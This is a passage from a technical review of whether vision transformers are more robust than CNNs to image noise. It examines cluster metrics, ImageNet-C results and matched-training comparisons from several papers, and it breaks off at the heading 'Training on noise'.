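homogeneity = (1/N) × the sum, over classes, of the largest number of the class's images found in any one cluster.

Suppose there are 20 beagles and 20 teapots. If 12 beagles form one cluster, the other eight form a second and the teapots form a third, purity is 1 and homogeneity is (12 + 20)/40 = 0.8. If all 40 images form one cluster, purity is 0.5 and homogeneity is 1. So purity falls when classes mix, and homogeneity falls when a class breaks into pieces. (Statistical software often uses "homogeneity" for something closer to purity. Athreya and Rosen themselves switch to "per-class purity" for homogeneity in one of their experiments.)

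Purity is trivially 1 when every image is its own cluster, and homogeneity is trivially 1 when all images are in one cluster. The method therefore chooses the threshold that maximizes 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. This choice requires the true labels, so the scores can be computed only on labeled data, where accuracy can also be measured.

### Accuracy under five kinds of noise

The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

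| Noise | Setting | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.0 | 89.5 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 91.5 (−4.5) | 63.0 (−26.5) |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10% of pixels | 62.0 (−34.0) | 10.0 (−79.5) |
| Speckle | not stated | 94.5 (−1.5) | 59.0 (−30.5) |
| Poisson (shot) | not stated | 89.5 (−6.5) | 10.0 (−79.5) |
| Uniform | not stated | 93.0 (−3.0) | 76.0 (−13.5) |

With 200 images, the standard errors of the noisy accuracies range from 1.6 to 3.5 points. The ViT's results for speckle, uniform and Gaussian noise each differ from the next by only three images, which is too few to rank the three types. The difference between the networks is much larger than the sampling error, at 6.5 points on clean images and at least 17 points under every kind of noise.

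ResNet-50 scored 10.0% under both salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise, which is exactly 20 images out of 200. A network that gave every image the same label would get the same score. Random guessing also averages 10%, but it would get exactly 20 right only about one time in eleven. The two types of noise therefore probably pushed nearly all of ResNet-50's outputs towards one class. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the classes were still separate from one another afterwards.

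Brightness may also confound the Poisson result. Athreya and Rosen write the noisy pixel as Poisson(λx), which has mean λx. Unless their code then divides by λ, the noise rescales the brightness of the whole image, and that change could explain ResNet-50's failure.

### Unequal noise strength

Salt-and-pepper noise did the most damage to the ViT, and Athreya and Rosen suggest that sudden, high-contrast changes are particularly disruptive to its features. But their salt-and-pepper noise was also stronger than their Gaussian noise. Setting a mid-grey pixel (0.5) to black or white changes it by 0.5. If this happens to 10% of pixels, the mean squared error is

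0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a power (mean squared change in pixel value) of 0.1² = 0.01. The salt-and-pepper noise, which affected 10% of pixels, had 2.5 times that power on mid-grey pixels and five times on black or white ones. For an image with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, it had about 3.1 times the power of the Gaussian noise. To match the Gaussian noise on mid-grey pixels, salt-and-pepper noise should affect only 4% of pixels.

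The difference in power may be even greater for brightness, the average of the three colour channels. If the salt-and-pepper code sets whole pixels to black or white, the channels change together, and the error in their average also has a variance of 0.025. Gaussian noise drawn separately for each channel partly cancels in the average, leaving a variance of 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. The salt-and-pepper noise would then have 7.5 times the power of the Gaussian noise in brightness. The published description is consistent with changing either whole pixels or individual channels.

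The extra noise power probably explains part of the 29.5-point difference between the ViT's Gaussian and salt-and-pepper results, and the type of noise may explain some of the rest. In a separate test of the same ViT on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 75.2% at severity 3 (σ = 0.08) to 68.3% at severity 5 (σ = 0.10). If accuracy kept falling at that rate, multiplying the noise power by 2.5 would lower it by about 14 points. This estimate is uncertain because its rate comes from a different test.

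The two tests also gave different accuracies for the ViT under Gaussian noise with a nominal σ of 0.1, at 91.5% in the first and 68.3% on CIFAR-10-C. Even the mildest CIFAR-10-C noise (σ = 0.04) reduced its accuracy to 88.7%. The most likely explanation is image size. A ViT-B/16 made for 224 × 224 images needs CIFAR-10 images enlarged sevenfold in each direction. CIFAR-10-C images already contain noise before they are enlarged, so enlargement spreads each random value into a blotch about seven pixels wide. If Athreya and Rosen added noise after enlarging the images, each of the 224 × 224 pixels got a separate random value, which makes the noise about seven times weaker at the scale of the original pixels. They may also have added it after normalisation, where σ = 0.1 corresponds to a smaller change in pixel value. Either choice could also have given ResNet-50 and the ViT different effective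 noise levels, since the two networks may use different input sizes and normalisation.

We can only guess at the strength of the speckle and uniform noise. If both also used 0.1, the mean squared error on mid-grey would be 0.0025 for speckle and 0.0033 for uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The ViT's accuracy follows that order, from highest under speckle to lowest under Gaussian noise, but ResNet-50 did no better under speckle than under Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 may be more sensitive to noise in bright areas, where speckle is strongest, or the speckle may have been stronger than we guessed.

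### Clusters under noise

To compare clusters, Athreya and Rosen recorded vectors from the last of ViT-B/16's twelve blocks and from the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50. On clean images, the ViT's classes form compact groups. Under Gaussian noise, these groups remain distinct at small thresholds but merge at lower thresholds than on clean images, and similar classes such as cats and dogs begin to overlap. Salt-and-pepper noise has a much larger effect, merging most classes into a single cluster at a low threshold.

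Even on clean images, ResNet-50's classes are less compact than the ViT's and merge at smaller thresholds. Some class groups survive Gaussian noise at small thresholds, but the clusters collapse almost completely under salt-and-pepper noise. These descriptions agree with the accuracies but come from reading diagrams. Athreya and Rosen give no purity, homogeneity or cluster counts for ResNet-50 under noise, so the size of the difference between the two networks' clusters is unknown.

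They do give scores for the ViT on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over three samples of 200 images.

| Images | Accuracy | Clusters | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
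| Fog, severity 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression, severity 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The rise from 33 to 128 clusters is much larger than the variation between samples. In a related count on clean images, ten samples gave between 18 and 52 clusters. Under the strongest noise, homogeneity falls to 0.37, so the largest piece of a typical class contains only seven or eight of its 20 images. Purity hardly changes. Athreya and Rosen conclude that noise breaks classes into small pieces without mixing them together.

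### Do the classes shatter or mix?

High purity is weaker evidence against mixing than it appears. Dividing the 200 images into 200 clusters is always an option, and it scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10/200 = 0.715. The method picks the best-scoring threshold, so its choice can't score less than that. When homogeneity is 0.37, purity must then be at least 0.86, however mixed the vectors are. (The clean scores in the table are the same as those at the best-scoring threshold, which suggests that the CIFAR-10-C test used this rule too.)

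After the ViT's first block, clean images form 199 clusters, with a purity of 1.00 and a homogeneity of 0.05. Purity is this high because the method found no useful way to group the images and left almost all of them on their own, not because the network has already separated the classes. Homogeneity stays below 0.25 up to the tenth block, then rises to 0.77 after the eleventh and 0.87 after the twelfth. The strongest Gaussian noise lowers the last block's homogeneity to between the clean-image values for the tenth and eleventh blocks.

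Bao and colleagues found that classes can break into pieces while all their vectors move closer together. A small example with three beagles and three teapots, represented as points on a line and compared by ordinary distance, shows how this can happen.

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Beagles | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.6, 1.2 |
| Teapots | 10, 11, 12 | 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 |
| Between-class variance | 25 | 0.64 |
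| Within-class variance | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Best-scoring number of clusters | 2 | 6 |
| Purity | 1 | 1 |
| Homogeneity | 1 | 0.33 |

On the clean line, neighbours in the same class are 1 apart and the gap between the classes is 8, so any threshold between those values finds both classes. On the noisy line, every distance is smaller, and the gap between the classes (0.4) is less than the gap between neighbours within a class (0.6). A threshold below 0.4 leaves six single points, one between 0.4 and 0.6 links only a beagle and a teapot, and one above 0.6 joins everything. The six single points get the best score, so the result looks like shattering even though the classes have moved next to each other.

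This also explains why Athreya and Rosen describe merging under salt-and-pepper noise and shattering on CIFAR-10-C. Once distances within classes are similar to distances between them, the same vectors can form fragments at a small distance threshold and a single mixed cluster at a large one.

Variance collapse alone can't explain the fragments, because shrinking all the vectors by the same factor would leave their clusters unchanged. The scatter within classes must also have grown relative to the distance between them, which lowers the separation ratio. Random noise in a long vector has this effect because it adds nearly the same amount to the squared distance between any two images. If the squared distance is 1 between two beagles and 8 between a beagle and a teapot, adding 10 to each gives 11 and 18, and the ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6. Noise affects a linear classifier less, because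 only noise along the directions it uses changes its output. This may be why the ViT still labels 68.3% of images correctly when the method can barely find its classes.

### Noise compared with blur and fog

Fragmentation isn't specific to noise. Gaussian noise at severity 3 and fog at severity 5 leave the ViT with similar accuracy (75.2% and 75.8%) and similar homogeneity (0.57 and 0.53). Across all 13 settings that Athreya and Rosen tested on CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between homogeneity and accuracy works out to 0.96. At severity 5, noise lowers both homogeneity and accuracy more than the other corruptions do. Homogeneity scores could therefore be used to estimate how much a corruption had damaged the ViT's performance, but they would be little help in identifying the corruption.

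Relative and absolute measures can also move in opposite directions. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) reports an example in a ResNet-18, a CNN, that classifies photographs of pets. Shu edited the background texture and measured how much the resulting changes in different channels cancelled one another in the class score, using a ratio in which values below 1 indicate cancellation. Blurring the images lowered the ratio from 0.906 to 0.619, so a larger share of the background's influence cancelled out. But the absolute background signal that remained grew from 0.00351 to 0.00559, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. The ratio alone would suggest that the network ignored backgrounds better when the images were blurred.

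### Differences between the two networks besides architecture

ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 differ in size and training as well as in their use of attention or convolution. The ViT has 86 million weights, and ResNet-50 has 26 million. The ViT was first trained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. Athreya and Rosen then fine-tuned it for CIFAR-10 on 5,000 images, but used 15,000 for ResNet-50, with a different learning rate and batch size. ResNet-50 was still less accurate before any noise was added.

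Fine-tuning can greatly change the number of clusters. In two tests on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, Athreya and Rosen report 260 clusters for a base-size ViT with 95.4% accuracy and 37 for one with 98.6%. The second result came from a separate comparison of six transformers, all fine-tuned in the same way, which had between 27 and 276 clusters. A difference in the number of clusters between one ViT and one ResNet could therefore easily come from something other than the architecture.

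The layers don't correspond exactly either. The ViT's vectors come from just before the last LayerNorm. ResNet-50's are described as coming from the feature map before global average pooling, but their stated length of 2,048 fits the pooled vector. Pooling removes much of the random variation, so if the clusters were computed before it, they would make ResNet-50's final representation look noisier than it is.

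### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, used a measure that needs no threshold. For each image, they ranked the other images by distance and defined k* as the rank of the first one from a different class. If the six nearest neighbours of a beagle are beagles and the seventh is a teapot, then k* = 7. Dividing k* by the number of images in the class gives a value up to about 1. Like the clusters, k* depends only on which images are closer than others, so it stays the same if all the distances shrink by the same factor.

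Kotyan and colleagues label each class by the skewness of its k* values, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. They call a class fractured if most values are low, with a tail of higher ones (skewness above 0.5), clustered if most are high (below −0.5), and overlapped if the skewness is in between. They applied this method to several networks' class scores for the 50,000 clean ImageNet validation images, 50 per class.

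| Network | Accuracy | Mean k* | Fractured | Overlapped | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 0.12 | 935 | 56 | 9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6% | 0.15 | 865 | 104 | 31 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 0.15 | 840 | 105 | 55 |
| ViT | 81.1% | 0.28 | 604 | 153 | 243 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 0.26 | 650 | 135 | 215 |
| ViT-B, from another test | 75.5% | 0.26 | 652 | 149 | 199 |

A CNN can have classes as compact as a transformer's, at least on clean images. Wide ResNet-50, a CNN, has 215 clustered classes, more than the second ViT. In the first four rows, CNNs and transformers appear to differ sharply, with nine clustered classes in ResNet-50 and 243 in the ViT. Kotyan and colleagues included the last two networks, Wide ResNet-50 and the second ViT, to compare them with versions trained to resist adversarial changes.

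The noise test covers only ResNet-50. The next table gives its results for increasing levels of Gaussian noise.

| σ | Accuracy | Mean k* | Classes not fractured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 0.12 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 73.2% | 0.10 | 44 |
| 0.08 | 70.5% | 0.09 | 28 |
| 0.12 | 65.8% | 0.08 | 16 |
| 0.18 | 56.5% | 0.06 | 9 |
| 0.26 | 42.4% | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.38 | 24.5% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.5% | 0.02 | 0 |

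With 50 images per class, a mean of 0.12 corresponds to the first neighbour from another class being about the sixth nearest. At σ = 1, the mean is 0.02, which corresponds to the nearest neighbour. Scattering the 50,000 images at random would give the same value, because nearly every neighbour would belong to another class. "Fractured" is therefore a misleading name at high noise levels, since the label covers both a class in several pieces and one completely mixed with others. The low homogeneity scores on CIFAR-10-C are ambiguous in the same way.

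The geometry of a representation can change well before the predicted labels do. In a smaller test with 16 broad classes of 80 images each, a truck's nearest neighbour from another class ranked about 35th on average among all its neighbours on clean images, and about ninth at σ = 0.18. ResNet-50 still labelled 75 of the 80 trucks correctly at that noise level, compared with 79 on clean images. The airplane class was clustered on clean images and overlapped at σ = 0.05, where ResNet-50 still labelled every airplane correctly. At σ = 0.12 the class was fractured, and accuracy was 95%. Kotyan and colleagues did not test a ViT, so we can't tell from this test whether its neighbourhoods would last longer under the same noise.

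### Networks trained on noisy images

In one experiment, CNNs cope better with Gaussian noise than transformers do. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, in *Are all layers created equal* (2025), followed class separation from layer to layer in ResNets and Swin transformers, which are vision transformers that limit attention to small windows of the image. For two classes with scatter W₁ and W₂ and means a distance D apart, their measure is

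(W₁ + W₂)/(2D²).

Lower values mean better separation. If the two classes have equal scatter, the measure equals 1/(4R), where R is the separation ratio for the pair.

Without noise, ResNet layers separated the classes better than Swin layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worse on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5, and divided the measure for clean images by the measure for noisy ones. They call the result the memorisation ratio, because a value above 1 means that a layer separates the noisy images better than the clean ones, as it might if it had fitted the noise.

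In both designs, the ratio fell over the first layers and rose over the later ones. It rose faster in the Swin transformers, and more so in deeper models. Extra depth reduced the Swin transformers' accuracy on clean images but slightly improved the ResNets'. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which they think smooths the image and passes cleaner features to later layers. However, the Swin transformers had the lower ratio in the early layers, which on its own would suggest that the noise affected their early features less.

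These results are compatible with the accuracies that Athreya and Rosen found. Zhou and colleagues studied what networks learn from noisy images, and trained them on a small dataset where ResNets already had the advantage. Athreya and Rosen's networks had never been fine-tuned on noise, and their ViT had learned from a far larger dataset. A transformer could plausibly do worse than a CNN under Zhou and colleagues' conditions and better under Athreya and Rosen's.

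### Feature similarity in CLIP

He, Yang and Wang (2026) make the opposite claim about networks not adapted to noise. Their method, PISA, adapts object detectors to corrupted images while the detectors are in use. To choose a source of stable features, they compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with its ViT-B/16. They displayed each network's features for one picture under different kinds of noise and marked the areas that still resembled its features for the original picture. ResNet-50 had more of these areas, and they concluded that its features were more robust. PISA therefore uses ResNet-50's first convolution and the BatchNorm after it.

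Unlike in the CIFAR-10 comparison, both encoders here come from CLIP, which is an advantage. But this comparison relies on visual inspection of feature maps that keep the layout of the picture. He and colleagues value this layout because a detector has to locate objects. Under noise, a map can preserve an object's outline without preserving the differences between beagles and other dogs.

Even measuring the similarity between clean and noisy features wouldn't show whether the classes remain separate. In the earlier four-number example, a beagle (5, 1, 3, 1) and a teapot (1, 5, 3, 1) have a cosine similarity of 20/36, or 0.56. If all the vectors also had a common component with a squared length of 400, the similarity would be 420/436, or 0.96. A noisy beagle with a similarity of 0.95 to its clean version would then appear almost unchanged, even though the clean beagle would be more similar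 to the teapot than to the noisy beagle.

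## Are vision transformers still more robust to noise when training is matched?

After the same training, a vision transformer usually keeps more of its accuracy on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet. But a CNN with a few parts of the transformer's design does about as well without attention. Both findings are based on averages over many corruptions, and the ranking can differ for Gaussian noise alone. In a 2021 comparison of nine networks, a mid-sized ViT did better than every CNN on average across corruptions but worse than every CNN under Gaussian noise.

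Most of this evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, so the particular networks are outdated. It is still useful because researchers tried to separate the effects of architecture from those of training, which Athreya and Rosen did not do in their comparison.

### Mean corruption error

Many of these comparisons report a single number for ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error (mCE). Write E(c, s) for a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E₀(c, s) for the error rate of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. Then

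CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E₀(c, s)

mCE = 100 × the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions.

Mean corruption error (mCE) is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. It is the average of a network's corruption errors (CEs) on 15 kinds of corruption, so Gaussian noise has a weight of one fifteenth and the three kinds of noise together have a weight of one fifth. A network can therefore have a worse mCE than another even though it handles noise better. For example, a network with a CE of 48 on all 15 corruptions has an mCE of 48, while a network with a CE of 60 on the three kinds of noise and 40 on the other twelve corruptions has an mCE of 44.

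The mCE also improves if a network makes fewer errors overall, including on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness relative to clean accuracy hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets. A fair comparison therefore needs networks with similar clean accuracy as well as similar training.

### Pre-training data and model size

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared ViTs with ResNets of several sizes. They used published checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) from three levels of pre-training, the first round of training on a large general collection of pictures. All the networks then had further training on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. The table gives some of their average accuracies on ImageNet-C, with clean accuracy in brackets. "x3" means a ResNet has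 three times the usual number of channels.

| Network (millions of weights) | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million | JFT-300M, 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 (23) | 46.1 (76.8) | 53.0 (80.1) | 51.3 (79.0) |
| ViT-B/16 (86) | 52.2 (77.9) | 65.8 (84.0) | 67.7 (84.1) |
| ResNet-50x3 (207) | 51.1 (80.0) | 59.9 (84.1) | 64.2 (84.9) |
| ViT-L/16 (307) | 49.3 (76.5) | 70.0 (85.1) | 76.1 (87.1) |
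| ResNet-101x3 (401) | 53.4 (80.3) | 63.1 (84.5) | 69.2 (86.3) |

More training data helped ViT-L/16 most. With ImageNet alone, it was four points behind ResNet-101x3 on corrupted images, and with either larger training set it was seven points ahead. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ViTs are less robust than ResNets of similar size when the training set is small. That holds for ViT-L/16, but ViT-B/16 did slightly better than ResNet-50x3 even with ImageNet alone, despite having fewer than half the weights and a lower clean accuracy.

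The fairest comparison in the table is between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50x3, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Their clean accuracies are almost equal, and the ViT is six points more accurate on corrupted images. But the two families had different training recipes, and the corrupted-image score is an average over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show Gaussian noise separately only in a graph. Most of their networks also take 384 × 384 input, so the noise was enlarged along with the images.

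### Gaussian noise and the corruption average

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared the same two families and reported accuracy separately for each corruption. Their CNNs were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are ResNets with GroupNorm in place of BatchNorm. GroupNorm computes its statistics separately for each image, so stored statistics can't have caused these networks' errors. All the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives percentage accuracy at severity 5, where Gaussian noise has σ = 0.38. The last column is the average of the 15 accuracies Paul and Chen reported for each network.

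| Network | Weights (millions) | Gaussian noise | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 26 | 26.3 | 30.2 |
| BiT R101x1 | 45 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
| BiT R50x3 | 217 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| BiT R101x3 | 388 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| BiT R152x4 | 937 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88 | 23.5 | 37.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 23.3 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 33.6 | 42.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 305 | 39.1 | 48.0 |

ViT-B/16 has a higher average accuracy across corruptions than any of the CNNs, including one with more than ten times as many weights, but it is less accurate than even the smallest CNN under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Its average is higher because it does better on other corruptions, such as elastic distortion, where it labels 41.9% of images correctly and the best CNN labels 27.5%. Paul and Chen say that ViTs did consistently better on every corruption except contrast, but their figures don't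 support this for noise.

Size matters more for the ViTs here than for the CNNs. ViT-L/16 scores almost 16 points higher than ViT-B/16 under Gaussian noise and beats all the CNNs. Widening a BiT network from R50x1 to R50x3 adds about ten points, but enlarging it further adds nothing. Which family is more robust to Gaussian noise therefore depends on which two networks we compare.

These results are for the strongest noise, and milder noise might give a different order. Paul and Chen report error rates averaged over all five severities for two of the networks. Under Gaussian noise, these correspond to accuracies of 65.0% for ViT-L/16 and 55.6% for BiT R101x3, so the ViT leads by 9.4 points on average but by only 2.9 at severity 5. They also measured how often the predicted label flips along a sequence of slightly perturbed versions of an image. With Gaussian noise, it flipped 7.4% of the time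 for ViT-L/16 and 11.9% for BiT R101x3.

The ViTs and BiT networks were trained on matched data but with different methods. As Paul and Chen point out, the ViTs used the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The BiT networks used SGD (stochastic gradient descent) without dropout. Some of the difference between the families may come from these choices.

### Matching the training recipe

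In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, and DeiT-S, a small ViT with 22 million, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The two networks reached almost the same clean accuracy, but DeiT-S did far better on ImageNet-C.

To test whether the training recipe was responsible, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a recipe closer to DeiT-S's. DeiT-S was trained with the AdamW optimiser and three kinds of augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. RandAugment applies random distortions and colour changes, MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.

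| Network | Recipe | Epochs | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard for CNNs | 100 | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S's recipe | 100 | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Best found: SGD, RandAugment and MixUp | 100 | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | Its own | 100 | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-101 | DeiT's full recipe | 300 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | DeiT's full recipe | 300 | 79.9 | 42.8 |
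| ResNet-200 | DeiT's full recipe | 300 | 82.1 | 40.8 |
| DeiT-B | DeiT's full recipe | 300 | 81.8 | 38.0 |

Training both architectures with the same recipe isn't necessarily a fair comparison. Switching ResNet-50 to AdamW, with no other change, worsened its mCE from 56.9 to 59.3. The best recipe for ResNet-50 kept SGD and dropped CutMix.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the training recipe is not the main reason for the difference, because DeiT-S stays ahead in every version. Training still had a large effect. At 100 epochs, the best recipe cut the difference by more than half, from 9.9 points to 4.3. Longer training with more augmentation lowered DeiT-S's mCE by 5.2 points. After 300 epochs, with nearly equal clean accuracy, the transformers led by about three points, although the ResNets in those pairs had more layers and ResNet-101 had twice as many weights as DeiT-S.

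They also tried distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 taught by a DeiT-S had an mCE of 54.2, compared with 49.3 for a DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 (lower is better). Each student's result was closer to that of its own architecture than to its teacher's. This supports an architectural cause, but it doesn't identify the part responsible. Transformer blocks contain LayerNorm, GELU and MLPs as well as self-attention, and the patch embedding differs from a ResNet's stem.

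In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on adversarial images, then tested both with a standard attack. ResNet-50 withstood the attack on 32.3% of images and DeiT-S on 40.3%. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's figure to 40.3% too, so the difference came from the activation function, not from attention. They did not report the same replacement for ImageNet-C, so we can't tell whether GELU would also help against random noise.

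### Changing a CNN one part at a time

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) added parts of transformers to CNNs to find which ones might explain transformers' robustness. They trained every small model with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept computation close to DeiT-S's. They started from four modified ResNets that use depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. In the three "inverted" versions, each block expands the number of channels in the middle instead of reducing it. These three differ in whether the depthwise convolution comes in the middle, first or last.

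Wang and colleagues tested three changes:

- a patch stem like a ViT's, with 16 × 16 filters that don't overlap
- larger depthwise filters, up to 13 × 13 instead of 3 × 3
- one normalisation layer and one activation function per block instead of three of each.

The table gives the mCE with the first change alone, the third alone, and all three together. Under the same recipe, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 51.2 and DeiT-S had 42.8.

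| Starting CNN | Unchanged | Patch stem | Fewer normalisation and activation layers | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise | 50.1 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 42.3 |
| Inverted, depthwise in the middle | 47.7 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, depthwise first | 47.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, depthwise last | 49.0 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 41.6 |

The patch stem had the largest effect, lowering the mCE by 4.0 to 5.8 points. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so the better mCE doesn't come from better recognition in general. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels gave little or no benefit, and 8 × 8 patches gave roughly half the full benefit.

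A 16-pixel patch stem shrinks the grid to 14 × 14 at once, so every later layer works at that coarse resolution. Wang and colleagues also added blocks to keep the computation constant. But they tested another stem, made of four small convolutions that each halve the grid, which shrinks it by the same factor of 16. With that stem, the mCE was 3.3 to 5.2 points higher than with patches. The coarse grid alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, and something about the large, separate filters must matter.

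Larger depthwise filters generally improved robustness, though the gains shrank as the filters grew. Using fewer normalisation and activation layers lowered the mCE by 0.7 to 2.9 points, as long as the remaining activation was in the right place. In the version with the depthwise convolution first, keeping the wrong activation raised the mCE to about 65. One possible explanation for the benefit is that fewer ReLUs leave fewer places where noise can turn into an offset, but this is untested because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and not the representations.

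The benefits don't always add up. In the inverted version with the depthwise convolution in the middle, the patch stem and 7 × 7 filters together gave an mCE of 41.1, and also removing layers raised the error to 42.1. Some of the differences from DeiT-S are also tiny. Wang and colleagues list the patch-stem version of this CNN at 42.5 in one table and 42.9 in another, so the depthwise CNN's 42.3 is close to a tie with DeiT-S's 42.8. The best CNN's lead of 1.9 points is more convincing.

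The distillation results support their explanation over the idea that robustness comes only from attention. With DeiT-S as the teacher, the fully modified CNNs reached 41.0 to 42.4 and the unmodified ones stayed between 47.9 and 50.8, both close to the results without a teacher.

At a larger scale, three of the four modified CNNs had a lower mCE than DeiT-B's 37.9, and the best reached 35.1. This comparison is less closely matched because Wang and colleagues trained the larger CNNs with the recipe for ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that adopts many of the transformers' design choices.

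Wang and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that a CNN without attention can match a ViT's average performance across corruptions. They don't show whether this holds for Gaussian noise, because the paper reports only the average for ImageNet-C. In Paul and Chen's results, ViT-B/16's good average came from corruptions other than noise, and a patch stem could improve a CNN's average in the same way.

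### Comparing each family at its best

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) object to matched recipes because a recipe that suits one family can handicap the other, and someone choosing a network wants to know how well each can do. They therefore compared published checkpoints of two CNNs, BiT and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT and Swin. All were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, each with its original training recipe.

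The main comparison uses new photographs, difficult photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, so it measures robustness in general rather than robustness to noise specifically. The next table gives percentage accuracy on three of the test sets.

| Network | Clean ImageNet | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R152x4 | 78.2 | 47.6 | 30.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 |
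| ViT-B/16 | 78.0 | 43.2 | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 47.1 |
| Swin-B | 84.7 | 59.6 | 49.7 |

The large differences here are between older and newer networks, or between small and large ones, rather than between CNNs and transformers. ConvNeXt-B, which has no attention, leads in all three columns. Pinto and colleagues suggest that design choices from transformers, such as GELU and LayerNorm, may be highly effective even without attention, but they add that too many other things differ to be sure.

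Comparisons of published checkpoints also depend on how the images are prepared. When Pinto and colleagues repeated their tests with a different preparation method, the accuracy of the smallest BiT network rose from 74.0% to about 80% on clean ImageNet and from 11.0% to 26.9% on the difficult photographs. That change is larger than many differences between architectures. Preparation affects noise tests more directly, because resizing alters the noise itself.

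Two checkpoints with the same name can also behave differently. Pinto et al. and Bhojanapalli et al. both tested networks on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and counted how often each network named the shape. For a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, Pinto et al. found 30.8% and Bhojanapalli et al. found 46.6%. For the smallest BiT network, their results agreed to within 0.2 points. This matters for noise because Gaussian noise destroys fine texture first, so a network that relies on shape should have an advantage. Given these figures, we can't say whether a ViT-B/16 relies on shape without specifying the checkpoint.

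### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

The newest CNN in these tests is ConvNeXt, from 2022, so the tests don't show how later networks compare. These include DINOv3, a 2025 family whose main models are ViTs that learn from unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues compared their modified CNNs with ConvNeXt and Swin, and report similar or better robustness for the modified CNNs on all their tests.

Results from 2025 are mixed. Athreya and Rosen's favour a heavily pre-trained ViT, while Zhou and colleagues' favour CNNs. Kim and colleagues' survey of 1,174 pretrained models covers many more designs, but it uses the models as originally trained, so their training recipes may differ.

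A ViT with large-scale pre-training is therefore a reasonable choice over a plain ResNet-50 for noisy images, but its size matters, since ViT-B/16 does poorly under strong Gaussian noise. Neither ViTs nor modern CNNs have a clear advantage in the corruption averages. To settle the question for Gaussian noise, someone would have to train a modern CNN and a ViT on the same data, each with a recipe that suits it, and report accuracy at each noise level.

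### Training on noise

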